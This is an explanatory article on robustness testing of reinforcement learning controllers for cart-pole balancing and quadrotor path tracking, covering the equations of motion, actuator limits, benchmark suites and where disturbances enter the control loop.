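# Testing the robustness of reinforcement learning controllers on cart-pole and quadrotor tracking tasks

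## What it means to test a learned controller against disturbances

A controller is a rule that turns sensor readings into motor commands. The autopilot of a small drone, for example, reads the drone's position and tilt many times a second and sets the speed of the propellers. Engineers traditionally derive such rules from equations of motion or tune them by hand. Reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, produces them by trial and error. A program tries actions, usually in a simulator, and repeatedly adjusts the rule towards actions that earn a higher score. The resulting rule can do very well in the simulator and then fail when the wind blows, a sensor drifts or the drone picks up a parcel. Robustness testing adds such disturbances on purpose and records how far the score falls.

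Much of this testing uses two small tasks: balancing a pole on a moving cart, and flying a quadrotor (a drone with four propellers) along a set path. The example here is the first task, known as cart-pole. A cart runs along a straight track with a pole hinged on top, and the controller can only push the cart left or right. Researchers have demonstrated both classical and learned controllers on this task since the mid-1980s.

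### The control loop and the search for a policy

The controller observes the state, which for cart-pole means the position and speed of the cart and the angle and turning speed of the pole. It computes an action, here a force on the cart. The plant, which is the engineers' word for the physical or simulated system under control, responds by moving to a new state, and the loop starts again. In the notation of control theory, as Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, set it out, one turn of the loop is

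$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t) + \eta_t$$

where *s* is the state, *a* the action, *f* the equations of motion and *η* whatever pushes the plant from outside. Reinforcement learning researchers usually write instead that the next state comes from a probability distribution *p*(· | *s*, *a*). The two forms describe the same loop, but a gust of wind has its own term in the first and vanishes into *p* in the second. That is why the reinforcement learning literature tends to treat a new disturbance as a new plant.

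Feedback alone gives a controller some resistance to disturbances. An upright pole is unstable, so a fixed sequence of forces planned in advance would fail at the first small error. A controller that measures the pole's lean can correct it whatever the cause, so a policy trained without outside pushes may still survive a few.

The policy, written *π*, is the learned rule, usually a neural network, that turns observations into actions. After each action the learner receives a reward. In the traditional cart-pole task this is 1 for every time step with the pole upright, as Yuan, Hall and colleagues (2021) describe in *safe-control-gym*, an open-source simulation suite for both tasks. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total, or return:

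$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

Here *r* is the reward and *γ*, a number no greater than 1, can make later rewards count for less. Control engineers more often minimise a cost, such as the squared distance from the target plus the squared effort. Negating the cost turns one problem into the other.

Almost every comparison includes two algorithms, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and soft actor-critic (SAC). PPO alternates between running the current policy to collect data and improving the policy on that data, and it removes the benefit of changing the policy too far in one update. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) tested variants on seven simulated robot tasks in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. On a scale where a random policy scores 0, the best version averaged 0.82 and the version with no limit on updates averaged −0.39. SAC, which Haarnoja, Zhou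 and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Soft Actor-Critic*, reuses old data and maximises reward plus a bonus for acting randomly.

Neither PPO nor SAC has a built-in disturbance model. Haarnoja and colleagues cite earlier work that found the randomness bonus makes policies robust to modelling errors. Yuan and colleagues credit PPO and SAC with no guarantee of robustness beyond the ordinary ability of neural networks to generalise, so experiments are needed to determine whether the learned controllers withstand disturbances.

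These comparisons include four classical controllers. A PID controller adds three corrections, which are proportional to the present error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change. A linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) uses a linear model of the plant, or a linear approximation near the target, to compute the feedback that minimises a quadratic cost. Model predictive control uses a model to plan a short sequence of commands, applies only the first, and plans again at the next step. Geometric control works directly on the set of all positions and orientations of a rigid body, so it can recover a drone that starts upside down. *Control of Complex Maneuvers for a Quadrotor UAV using Geometric Methods* (Lee, Leok and McClamroch, 2010) applied it to quadrotors.

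### A definition of robustness

Robustness is the degree to which a controller keeps its performance over a stated set of disturbances. Calling a controller "robust" without stating the set is unclear, because a cart-pole policy might cope with any pole from half to twice the usual length and still drop the pole as soon as the angle sensor becomes noisy. The set may include disturbances in the narrow sense, which are unplanned changes to the controller's sensor readings, its commands or the forces on the plant. It may also include parameter mismatch, which is a difference between the training and test plants, such as a longer pole.

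The usual formal version treats each possibility as a plant *P* in a set 𝒰 and looks for

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P \in \mathcal{U}}\ J(\pi, P)$$

The goal is to find the policy whose worst result across the set of plants is best. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that this problem is NP-hard for general sets, which means that no known method solves all cases efficiently. Theorists therefore commonly assume that the worst case can differ freely from one state to the next. Applied to cart-pole, this assumption would allow a pole that is long while it leans left and short while it leans right. A policy that guards against this impossible pole gives up performance for no benefit.

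The main alternative replaces the minimum with an average over some probability distribution *D* of plants:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{P \sim D}\left[J(\pi, P)\right]$$

*Robust Successor Features* (2026) takes this route, on the grounds that worst-case analysis is too pessimistic because it treats the environment as an opponent. The two objectives can disagree about which policy is better. Suppose that two policies each try to balance three poles for up to 250 steps, with these invented results:

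| | Short pole | Usual pole | Long pole | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 250 | 250 | 130 | 210 | 130 |
| Policy B | 200 | 195 | 190 | 195 | 190 |

Policy A does better on average, and policy B does better in the worst case. The average depends on how often each pole is tested. If the long pole made up more than about 47% of cases, with the rest split evenly, B would also do better on average. The worst case depends entirely on the range of poles tested. If the set included a pole so long that both policies dropped it immediately, the worst case would no longer distinguish them.

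Published work mixes worst-case and average performance. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a library and benchmark with 17 robust learning methods, states the max-min objective but reports scores averaged over the tested conditions. Averaging is reasonable, but the method with the best average score may still have a poor worst case.

### What robustness is not

Nominal performance is the score with no disturbance and no parameter mismatch. The table shows it in the column for the usual pole, where A beats B by 55 steps. Vernade and colleagues point out that the control literature contains many designs that are optimal for the nominal plant but lack robust stability, which often makes them useless in practice. By contrast, Brunke, Greeff and colleagues observe in their review of the field, *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021), that controllers with worst-case guarantees are conservative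 and usually perform poorly. In a numerical example in *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018), optimising for the worst case raised the worst-case reward from 31.51 to 38.69, but possibly lowered rewards on other plants in the set.

Safety, in the sense of constraint satisfaction, is a separate property. The traditional cart-pole reward counts only the steps with the pole upright, so a policy could earn full reward while running the cart steadily to the right, until it hits the end of the track. A requirement that the cart stay within a metre of the centre is a constraint, which a controller either satisfies or violates. Brunke and colleagues grade controllers by whether they guarantee such a constraint, satisfy it with a stated probability, or are only penalised for breaking it.

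A controller can score highly under disturbance while breaking a safety limit in every episode. Chen and colleagues had a simulated robot arm open a drawer under conditions outside its training range. PPO trained in randomised simulators and a method with safety built in both succeeded 99.6% of the time. However, PPO never kept within its limit on joint strain, while the other method did so in 84% of episodes.

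Robustness also differs from adaptation. If the usual pole is replaced with a longer one, a robust controller still works with the rule it already has, whereas an adaptive controller changes its rule while running until it suits the new pole. Brunke and colleagues make the same distinction for classical methods, where robust control uses one fixed controller for all expected disturbances and adaptive control adjusts the controller to the current parameters.

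Vernade and colleagues simulate a simple oscillating system whose damping drops a hundredfold halfway through a run. Their adaptive controller changes its gains sharply when this happens and keeps following its target. By contrast, the learned policy in *Learning End-to-End Control for Omnidirectional Aerial Motion on Overactuated Tilt-rotor Quadrotors* (2026) flew a real drone carrying an extra kilogram without being retrained. This changed the drone's mass by 33%, although training had varied it by only 10% either way. The drone held its orientation, but its position error grew. The distinction between adaptation and robustness is less clear for policies with memory, which can detect a longer pole from recent observations and act differently without any change to the network's weights.

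### The usual experiment

In the standard test, researchers train a policy without disturbances, freeze it, then increase one disturbance step by step and plot the score. Glossop, Panerati and colleagues (2022) used this test in *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection*. They trained four kinds of policy on an undisturbed cart-pole, starting each episode from a random state, though two of the four methods supply their own disturbance during training through a learned opponent. They then added one disturbance at a time to the observations, the actions or the forces on the plant, starting at sizes that all or most policies could handle and increasing them until every policy failed. Each point on their plots averages 25 episodes of at most 250 steps.

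The resulting plot of score against disturbance size is a robustness curve. Its value at size zero is the nominal performance. Some curves slope down gently, while others stay flat and then drop sharply, typically at the size where the policy can no longer hold the pole up at all. If two curves cross, which policy is more robust depends on how large a disturbance is expected.

If the policy kept learning during the test, the test would measure adaptation, so the policy is frozen first. Because the policy was trained without disturbances, the test shows how it handles disturbances it has never met, which is often the situation on a real machine. The test does not show how well the same algorithm could do after training with those disturbances. Glossop and colleagues also started every test episode from the same state, which makes the comparison fair but a little narrow, since a policy might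 do well from that state and badly from another.

Larger benchmarks also test a frozen policy against graded disturbances. Chen and colleagues tested 20 algorithms under 220 conditions at four levels of severity. On their simulated walking robots, for example, gravity was off by 10% at the mildest level and 40% at the harshest. Robust methods beat standard ones at every level, but their lead shrank from 10.3 points at the mildest to 5.1 at the harshest, on a scale normalised for each task. Testing only at the mildest level would have overstated their advantage at the harshest.

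### Why small tasks, and what people infer from them

Testing in simulation is faster than testing on hardware and avoids real crashes. Glossop and colleagues tested four policies with five shapes of disturbance, each applied in three places. This produced 60 curves, each with many points and 25 episodes per point. On hardware, most of the episodes at the strong-disturbance end of each curve would end in crashes. Yuan and colleagues report that one copy of their simulator on a quad-core processor collects data 10 to 20 times faster than real time. PPO and SAC needed roughly 1,000 simulated seconds to match the starting performance of a controller with a rough model of the plant, which takes a minute or two to simulate at that speed.

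Simulated tests are also repeatable, so anyone with the same configuration file can rerun the same push at the same moment on a different controller. LQR and model predictive control need the equations of motion, which are known and short for a small task. A researcher can therefore test a learned policy and a classical controller on the same plant and have some hope of understanding why one fails first.

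Engineers are interested in cart-pole results mainly for what they suggest about other systems. That use depends on two transfer claims, which are claims that a result from one setting will hold in another. The first is that the method with the best curve in simulation should also be the best on a real quadrotor. This is open to doubt because, as Glossop and colleagues note, many simulators are fully deterministic, learners tend to exploit this, and simple simulators often leave out delays between a command and its effect. The second is that a result on a system with few dimensions will hold on one with many. Cart-pole has four state variables and a single action, while the simulated humanoid that Haarnoja and colleagues used as a hard case for SAC has 21 action dimensions and feet that strike the ground.

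Both inferences concern the order of the methods more than their exact scores, which makes them easier to justify. Every score may fall on a real vehicle, but the ranking still holds if the scores fall by similar amounts. The ranking fails when one method relied more than the others on something the simulator had and the vehicle lacks, such as commands that take effect instantly.

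## The two test tasks: balancing a cart-pole and flying a quadrotor along a path

The physics of the cart-pole and the quadrotor comes down to a few short equations, so one can work out by hand the largest push a perfect controller could survive. This limit helps interpret a robustness curve, because a score that drops sharply at a certain push may reflect either a poor policy or a motor that is too weak.

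### The physics of the cart-pole

For a cart-pole without friction, Yuan and colleagues use equations of motion equivalent to these:

$$\ddot\theta = \frac{(m_c+m_p)\,g\sin\theta - (F + m_p l\,\dot\theta^2\sin\theta)\cos\theta}{l\left[\tfrac43(m_c+m_p) - m_p\cos^2\theta\right]}$$

$$(m_c+m_p)\,\ddot x = F + m_p l\,\dot\theta^2\sin\theta - m_p l\,\ddot\theta\cos\theta$$

*x* is the cart's position, *θ* is the pole's angle from vertical (positive to the right) and *F* is the force on the cart. The cart has mass *m_c*, the pole has mass *m_p*, *l* is half the pole's length and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. One dot over a symbol means speed and two dots mean acceleration. In the first equation, the term with *g* represents gravity tipping a leaning pole further over. The force *F* counters this by driving the cart back under the pole. The second equation includes the swinging pole's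 pull on the cart.

The cart-pole has two degrees of freedom, the cart's position and the pole's angle, but only one force acts on it. *Cart-pole system* (UCSB, 2010), a course note that derives the equations, calls such systems underactuated. The controller cannot choose the two accelerations separately. To move the cart to the right, it must first push left so that the pole leans right, and then follow the pole. If it pushed right first, the pole would tip left and the controller would have to reverse the push. Control engineers call a plant that has to start off in the wrong direction non-minimum phase.

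A policy can learn this manoeuvre from failures alone. Anderson (1987) trained a small neural network on the task in *Strategy Learning with Multilayer Connectionist Representations*. When the cart was near the right end of the track, the trained network balanced the pole slightly to the left of vertical. Keeping the pole there took mostly leftward pushes, which brought the cart back to the middle.

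### How far the pole can lean

Close to upright, sin *θ* is nearly *θ* and cos *θ* is nearly 1, and the first equation reduces to

$$\ddot\theta = \lambda^2\left(\theta - \frac{F}{(m_c+m_p)g}\right), \qquad \lambda^2 = \frac{g}{l\left(\frac{4}{3} - \frac{m_p}{m_c+m_p}\right)}$$

Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) linearise the cart-pole about the same point to design an LQR controller. Anderson's cart had a mass of 1 kg and the pole 0.1 kg, with *l* = 0.5 m, which makes *λ* about 4 per second. With no force on the cart, a small lean soon starts to double about every 0.17 seconds. Anderson's controller acted 50 times a second, or about nine times in the period an uncorrected lean takes to double.

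Suppose now that the motor can push with a force of at most *F*_max. Whether the pole is past saving depends on its lean and its turning speed together, in the combination *s* = *θ* + *θ̇*/*λ*. Differentiating *s* and substituting the linearised equation gives

$$\dot s = \lambda\left(s - \frac{F}{(m_c+m_p)g}\right)$$

If *s* is larger than *F*_max/((*m_c* + *m_p*)*g*), the right-hand side stays positive even at full force. Then *s* keeps growing and the pole falls whatever the controller does. The same holds for a lean to the left, so recovery requires

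$$\left|\theta + \frac{\dot\theta}{\lambda}\right| < \frac{F_{\max}}{(m_c+m_p)g}$$

For a 1 N motor on Anderson's cart, the limit is 0.093 radians, or 5.3 degrees. A pole leaning 4 degrees and falling at 0.1 radians per second has *s* = 0.095, so no controller can save it. A pole leaning 8 degrees but swinging back up at 0.2 radians per second has *s* = 0.089, so a good controller can still save it if the track is long enough.

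A steady external push shrinks this margin by using up control authority, the force or torque the actuators can still add before they reach their limit. If a 0.5 N wind blows the cart to the right, the controller uses half of its 1 N to cancel the wind. The largest leftward lean it can recover from falls from 0.093 to 0.046 radians, while the largest rightward lean rises to 0.139 because the wind helps. No controller, learned or designed, can do better than this. Every robustness curve has to drop near the point where control authority runs out, and gaps between methods there are weak evidence of how good the methods are.

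Anderson's motor pushed with 10 N, for which the formula gives a limit of 0.93 radians, or 53 degrees. The linear approximation is inaccurate that far from upright. The limit is also far beyond the 12 degrees at which Anderson counted the pole as fallen, so an episode on this version of the task usually ends well before the motor's force becomes insufficient.

The same calculation helps explain failures under parameter mismatch. Doubling *l* to 1 m lowers *λ* to 2.8 per second, so the longer pole falls more slowly, but the limit on a stationary lean does not change. If a policy trained on the usual pole drops the longer one, the cause is therefore probably that its pushes are timed for a faster pole, rather than a lack of force.

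### One name, several tasks

Pole balancing is older than reinforcement learning. Duan, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control*, trace it back to a 1908 article by Stephenson and to learning experiments by Donaldson in 1960, Widrow in 1964, and Michie and Chambers in 1968. Barto, Sutton and Anderson (1983) set the version that most later work copied in *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems*. They showed that two simple adaptive elements could learn to balance a simulated pole by applying forces to the base of the cart. Jervis and Fallside (1992) had the same controller learn on a physical pendulum in *Pole Balancing on a Real Rig Using a Reinforcement Learning Controller*. They knew of no earlier reinforcement learning controller that had learned on a real inverted pendulum in real time.

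Anderson's 1987 study used the 1983 task and describes it in full. At each step, the controller must push the cart left or right with a force of 10 N. Its only feedback is a signal of −1 when the pole passes 12 degrees or the cart passes 2.4 m from the centre. Random pushes lasted about 12 steps before failure. A one-layer network lasted about 16 steps, and a two-layer network averaged 120,000 by the end of its runs, after roughly 8,000 failures. Anderson also points out that, within 12 degrees of upright, a linear function of the state is enough to choose successful pushes. The learner needed the second layer to predict failure, which it had to do to improve. The finished policy could therefore be very simple, even when a large neural network is used to balance the same pole.

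Fixed pushes also keep the pole from coming to rest. On Anderson's cart, each 10 N push changes the pole's turning speed by about 0.29 radians per second, so even a perfect policy has to keep alternating between left and right.

Many researchers now encounter this task as CartPole-v1 in Gymnasium, the maintained successor to OpenAI's Gym library. People downloaded Gymnasium more than a million times in April 2025, according to the paper *Gymnasium* (2024). CartPole-v1 keeps the fixed pushes and both failure limits but gives one point per step and ends the episode after 500 steps, according to the Farama Foundation's documentation page, *Cart Pole*. The physical constants listed in a reimplementation on docs.rs, a Rust documentation site, are still Anderson's. A later edition of the Farama Foundation page adds an option to restore the 1983 scoring of 0 per step and −1 at failure, so two sets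 of results reported on CartPole-v1 may be based on different rewards.

Each episode of CartPole-v1 starts with all four state variables between −0.05 and 0.05, so *s* is 0.063 at worst. Even a 1 N motor could handle that, and this one supplies 10 N. Without disturbances, the task needs far less force than the motor can supply, so a perfect nominal score does not measure how much force the policy has in reserve.

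Duan and colleagues let the controller choose any force within a range. Their balancing reward is 10 − (1 − cos *θ*) minus a tiny penalty for effort. Because an episode ends when the pole's angle *θ* reaches 0.2 radians, the angle term subtracts at most 0.02 points out of 10. The reward therefore still depends almost entirely on keeping the pole up, even though it looks like a measure of accuracy. Their swing-up task is much harder, since the controller must first swing the pole upright and then balance it. The reward is cos *θ*, which is −1 for a hanging pole and 1 for an upright one.

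Yuan and colleagues offer two rewards for stabilising the cart-pole with a continuous force. One is the traditional point per upright step. The other is the negative of a quadratic cost,

$$J^Q = \frac12\left(\sum_{i=0}^{L} e_i^{T} Q\, e_i + \sum_{i=0}^{L-1} v_i^{T} R\, v_i\right)$$

where *e_i* is the difference between the full state **x** and its target at step *i*, *v_i* is the same difference for the control input **u**, and the matrices *Q* and *R* set how heavily each kind of error counts. A policy that sways from side to side for the whole episode can earn full marks for staying upright and a poor score on this cost.

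| Version | Action | Reward per step | Episode ends early if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson | 10 N left or right | 0, then −1 at failure | lean over 12° or cart over 2.4 m from centre |
| CartPole-v1 | 10 N left or right | 1 | lean over 12° or cart over 2.4 m from centre |
| Duan and colleagues, balancing | any force in a range | almost exactly 10 | lean over 0.2 rad (11.5°) or cart over 2.4 m from centre |
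| Duan and colleagues, swing-up | any force in a range | cos *θ* | cart over 3 m from centre (penalty of 100) |
| Yuan and colleagues | any force in a range | 1, or minus the quadratic cost | lean over a set threshold, when the reward is 1 per step |

Robustness curves from different rows cannot be compared directly, because the curve stays flat until the pole starts to fall under the survival rewards, but starts to bend as soon as the disturbance makes the pole wobble under the quadratic cost.

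### Cart-pole as the easy end of a benchmark

Duan and colleagues included cart-pole among the simplest of their 31 tasks, which ranged up to a simulated humanoid with 28 actuated joints and 142 observed quantities. Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), the forerunner of PPO, was their strongest method on balancing, where it averaged 4,870 points out of a possible 5,000. On swing-up it averaged 247 out of a possible 500. Both averages include the early part of training, when the controller still performed poorly.

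Each basic task also had harder versions. One hid all speeds from the controller. Another added sensor noise and delayed every cart-pole action by 0.15 seconds, long enough for an error on Anderson's cart to grow by about 80%. In a third, the pole varied between episodes from 0.5 to 1.5 times its usual length.

Adding noise and delay changed the ranking of the methods. Truncated natural policy gradient, a close relative of TRPO, scored 3,986 on ordinary balancing, well behind TRPO's 4,870. With noise and delay, it scored 916 out of about 1,000, while TRPO scored 606. The comparison is rough because the policies had memory in the harder versions but not in the basic task, and truncated natural policy gradient's score on the basic task varied widely over five runs. Still, it is an early case in which the ranking on plain cart-pole poorly predicted the ranking on a disturbed one.

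### The quadrotor in one, two and three dimensions

A quadrotor's propellers all push in the same direction relative to its body. The simplest model allows only vertical motion. Its state is the height and vertical speed, its input is the total thrust *T*, and its equation of motion is *z̈* = *T*/*m* − *g*. Yuan and colleagues include this version partly for teaching.

Their two-dimensional quadrotor moves in a vertical plane. Its six state variables are the horizontal position and speed, the vertical position and speed, and the tilt and tilting speed. The two inputs are the thrusts *T*₁ and *T*₂ of a pair of motors on each side:

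$$\ddot x = \frac{\sin\theta\,(T_1+T_2)}{m}, \qquad \ddot z = \frac{\cos\theta\,(T_1+T_2)}{m} - g, \qquad \ddot\theta = \frac{(T_2-T_1)\,d}{I_{yy}}$$

Here *θ* is the drone's tilt, *m* its mass, *d* the sideways distance from its centre to the motors, and *I_yy* its resistance to turning. The sum of the thrusts lifts the drone, and their difference turns it. When the drone is level, sin *θ* is zero and the thrusts do not push it sideways, so it must tilt before it can move left or right. Like the cart-pole, it is underactuated.

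The full three-dimensional model has at least 12 state variables, which are three each for position, velocity, orientation and turning rate. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024) use 17 in *What Matters in Learning A Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real RL Policy for Quadrotor Control?*, which examines the training choices that help a policy fly a real drone. One extra variable comes from describing orientation with four numbers (a quaternion). The other four are the speeds of the rotors, which take time to respond:

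$$\dot\Omega_j = \frac{\Omega_{\text{cmd},j}-\Omega_j}{T_m}, \qquad f_j = k_f\,\Omega_j^2$$

The speed *Ω* of each rotor *j* approaches its commanded value at a rate set by the motor time constant *T_m*, and the rotor's thrust *f* grows with the square of *Ω*. The 2D equations above leave out this lag, so a change in thrust takes effect immediately.

### Holding still in a side wind

Take a drone of 27 g, about the mass of the Crazyflie, a palm-sized drone popular in research. It weighs 0.265 N. To hover in a steady side wind that pushes with force *W*, it must lean into the wind until the sideways part of its thrust cancels *W* and the upward part still carries its weight:

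$$T\sin\theta = W, \qquad T\cos\theta = mg, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \tan\theta = \frac{W}{mg}$$

To counter a wind of 0.05 N, the drone has to tilt 10.7 degrees. This raises the required thrust by less than 2%, so the wind takes up very little of the drone's control authority. The delay before the drone can respond causes more trouble. A controller can cancel a push on a cart at its next step if the motor is strong enough, but the drone has to tilt before it can push back. Until it does, this wind accelerates it at 1.85 m/s², and after 0.2 seconds it is almost 4 cm off its target.

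Squaring and adding the two force equations gives the strongest wind in which the drone can hold its height:

$$W_{\max} = \sqrt{T_{\max}^2 - (mg)^2}$$

The table gives the limits with and without a parcel, assuming that full thrust is 1.6 times the weight of the empty drone. Chen, Yu and colleagues set this cap when they retrained a rival policy for the Crazyflie.

| Parcel | Total weight | Strongest side wind | Tilt in that wind |
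|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.265 N | 0.33 N | 51° |
| 5 g | 0.314 N | 0.28 N | 42° |
| 10 g | 0.363 N | 0.22 N | 31° |
| 15 g | 0.412 N | 0.10 N | 14° |

The first 5 g of parcel weight reduces the wind force the quadrotor can withstand by 0.05 N, and the last 5 g reduces it by 0.12 N. Even with an ideal controller, a curve of robustness against parcel weight in a moderate wind would therefore stay fairly flat and then drop sharply.

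The real limit is somewhat lower because the drone uses the same motors to lift and turn. When every motor is at full thrust, the drone can turn only by slowing some of them, which reduces lift. A policy that flies at the limit in the table would lose height whenever a gust tipped the drone.

### The path and how fast to fly it

In a tracking task, the target moves. The software of Yuan and colleagues can generate circles, sinusoids, figures of eight and squares. Chen, Yu and colleagues define their figure of eight, with distances in metres, as

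$$p(t) = \left[\cos\frac{2\pi t}{T},\ \ \frac{1}{2}\sin\frac{4\pi t}{T},\ \ 1\right]$$

where *T* now stands for the time per lap. They flew it with laps of 15, 5.5 and 3.5 seconds, at top speeds of 0.6, 1.6 and 2.5 m/s. Differentiating the formula twice gives the acceleration, and from that the tilt, ignoring air resistance. The peak tilt is about 2 degrees on the slow lap, 16 on the normal one and 35 on the fast one. The lap time thus works as a difficulty setting. On a real Crazyflie, their policy's average error rose from 1.6 cm on the slow lap to 5.1 cm on the fast one.

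With thrust capped at 1.6 times its weight, the 27 g drone could not fly this path at constant height in much less than 2.6 seconds, however good its controller. A steady 0.05 N wind from the worst direction would raise the shortest possible lap time to about 2.8 seconds. The same wind would therefore disturb a slow lap only mildly but could make a lap near that limit impossible, so the effect of a given wind strength depends on the path and the speed.

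Chen, Yu and colleagues also flew a pentagram at constant speed and a zigzag of straight lines between random points. Both paths have sharp corners, which would take infinite acceleration to follow exactly. At 1 m/s, the velocity has to change by 1.9 m/s at each tip of the pentagram. The 27 g drone needs at least 0.16 seconds to make that change at constant height, plus the time to tilt. Every controller must cut the corner, so the score measures how well it chooses where to cut. Even a perfect controller would have some error, so a small rise in error under disturbance is harder to interpret than on a smooth path.

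The training paths also matter, because a policy trained and tested on a single circle could do well by learning just that circle. Chen, Yu and colleagues trained their policy on random smooth curves and random zigzags, then tested it on a figure of eight and a pentagram, which it had not seen in training.

### What the controller receives and what it commands

Controllers that fly the same path may receive different information. Yuan and colleagues give the learned policy the state and the target on the path. Chen, Yu and colleagues give their policy the drone's velocity, its orientation, and the direction and distance to the next 10 points on the path, spaced 0.05 seconds apart. These points cover the next half second, or up to 1.25 m of path at the study's top speed. With this preview, a policy can tilt the drone before it reaches a corner. Model predictive control also looks ahead when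 it plans, so the amount of preview a policy receives can affect how the methods rank.

The action also differs. In the 2D task, the policy sets the motor thrusts directly. Chen, Yu and colleagues' policy instead commands a total thrust and three turning rates, which a conventional controller on the drone converts into motor speeds. They chose this arrangement because earlier work had found it more robust to differences between simulator and drone. One of the policies they compared against commanded rotor speeds directly.

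This choice changes what a robustness test measures. If a gust rotates the drone, a policy that commands thrusts has to correct the rotation itself. If the policy commands turning rates, an inner controller corrects most of the rotation, and the policy deals mainly with the remaining drift. "Noise on the action" also means an error in thrust for a policy that commands thrusts, but an error in turning rate for one that commands turning rates. Comparing a policy that has an inner controller with one that doesn't therefore partly measures the inner controller.

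### safe-control-gym, the suite that joins the two tasks

Cart-pole and quadrotor results often appear together because Yuan and colleagues put both tasks in one suite, *safe-control-gym*. They built it because control engineers and reinforcement learning researchers had few shared tools for comparing their methods. Brunke and colleagues, reviewing the field, had also called for realistic physics-based benchmarks. The suite simulates motion with the PyBullet physics engine and keeps the standard Gym interface, so existing learning code works on it unchanged.

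Its main addition is a symbolic model. At the start of each episode, the suite can give the controller the equations of motion, the cost function and the constraints as formulas written in CasADi, a software package for symbolic mathematics and optimisation. LQR uses the derivatives of these formulas, while PPO and SAC don't use the formulas and learn only from numerical data. The formulas don't have to match the simulated plant, so a researcher can give the controller a model with the wrong masses and measure how well it performs. This tests classical methods under parameter mismatch, much as a learned policy is tested.

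Each constraint has the form *c*(**x**, **u**) ≤ 0, where *c* is a function of the state **x** and the control input **u**. For instance, a user can limit the cart's position or a motor's thrust. At every step, the suite reports whether the controller has met the constraints, separately from the reward.

The configuration file that makes a test repeatable also sets disturbances to the observations, the actions or the forces on the system, and changes to the masses, pole length and starting state. Google's *realworldrl-suite* also perturbs actions, observations and physical quantities, and covers a humanoid as well as cart-pole, but neither it nor OpenAI's *safety-gym* has symbolic models. The Dynamic Systems Lab in Toronto, which built *safe-control-gym*, lists a competition on safe robot learning at the 2022 IROS robotics conference on its *safe robot learning* page.

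### Difficulties the tasks contain and difficulties they leave out

Yuan and colleagues describe all their plants as unstable, but errors grow in different ways. Delay is an especially severe test on the cart-pole because a small lean grows exponentially, and a controller that reacts a few steps late may never recover. A quadrotor near hover drifts more gently at first. A small constant imbalance between its motors makes the tilt grow with the square of time and the sideways position with the fourth power of time, so the drone can seem almost unaffected for a moment and then move well off its path.

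Actuator limits matter on both systems, but they show up in a test only if the disturbance is large enough or the path fast enough. On the cart-pole, the controller must also start by moving the cart in the wrong direction. The quadrotor controller has to follow a moving target while handling the coupling between lift and sideways motion.

The sizes of the plants show how far both are from a legged robot:

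| Plant | State variables or observations | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1D quadrotor | 2 | 1 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 1 |
| 2D quadrotor | 6 | 2 |
| 3D quadrotor | 12 to 17 | 4 |
| Full humanoid of Duan and colleagues | 142 | 28 |

A humanoid differs from a cart-pole and a drone in more than size. A cart-pole and a drone in free flight make no new contacts, so their equations stay smooth. When a humanoid's foot lands, the forces change abruptly, and a small disturbance can determine whether the foot lands at all. The humanoid's observations therefore include contact forces. Its joints also let it absorb a push in many ways, such as taking a step or swinging an arm, while the cart can only move left or right.

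The plants are also unusually easy to observe. In *A Benchmark Environment Motivated by Industrial Control Problems*, Hein, Depeweg and colleagues (2017) class cart-pole as a deterministic task and contrast it with machines such as gas turbines, where important variables are hidden, effects are delayed and blurred, and the noise changes with operating conditions. Neither task usually involves vision. Chen, Yu and colleagues got the real drone's position, velocity and orientation from a motion-capture system in the room, 100 times a second. A drone that relied on a camera would have to estimate all three, and a gust that shook the drone could blur the image just when the controller needed it.

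## Where disturbances enter, what shape they take and how large they are

Many robustness curves give the size of a disturbance in newtons, but that number means little without the location and duration of the push. On Anderson's cart-pole, a 10 N motor easily counters a 1 N push on the cart. If the same push is applied to the tip of the pole, the pole falls even with the motor at full force, because holding it upright would take 21 N.

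### Five points of entry

One turn of the control loop, with every kind of disturbance included, looks like this:

$$a_t = \pi(s_t + n_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = f_\psi(s_t,\ a_{t-k} + d_t) + \eta_t$$

Here *n* is an error in the observation, *d* is an error in the action and *η* is the effect of an outside force. *ψ* stands for the plant's parameters, such as its masses and lengths, and *k* is the number of steps a command is delayed. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark with more than 60 simulated tasks, similarly has separate modules that alter the policy's observations, its commands and the environment's response. Users can also corrupt the reward, but that affects only a policy that is still learning.

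Observation errors represent sensor noise or drift. On the cart-pole they have four components, each in a different unit. An error of 0.1 could mean 10 cm of cart position, which is harmless, or 0.1 radians of lean, which is nearly half the angle at which Anderson counted the pole as fallen. A constant angle error can shift the cart without tipping the pole over. The cart can rest only where the policy's response to the false lean cancels its response to being off centre. If the policy pushes as hard for 0.1 radians of lean as for a metre of offset, an angle error of 0.1 radians makes the cart settle a metre from the centre.

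An action error means the motors do something other than what the policy commanded. Glossop and colleagues add this error to the force on the cart or to the thrust of each quadrotor motor. They also apply external forces, which are a tap on the pole and wind on the quadrotor's centre of mass.

Parameter changes differ from added forces because they also alter the effect of every command. A 5 g parcel on a 27 g drone acts like a steady downward push of 0.05 N, but it also makes each newton of thrust accelerate the drone 16% less. *Cascaded TD3-PID Hybrid Controller for Quadrotor Trajectory Tracking in Wind Disturbance Environments* (Zhang, Chai and colleagues, 2026) changed a simulated drone's mass and inertia at random every three seconds, within a range of 30%, and a plain PID controller could not finish the path under these changes.

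A delay does the most harm when the pole is moving fast and none while it stands still. In the linearised model of the last section, a controller that pushes in proportion to the pole's lean and turning speed cannot keep the pole up with any gains once the delay reaches √2/*λ*, which is 0.36 seconds on Anderson's cart. The range of gains that work becomes narrow well before that.

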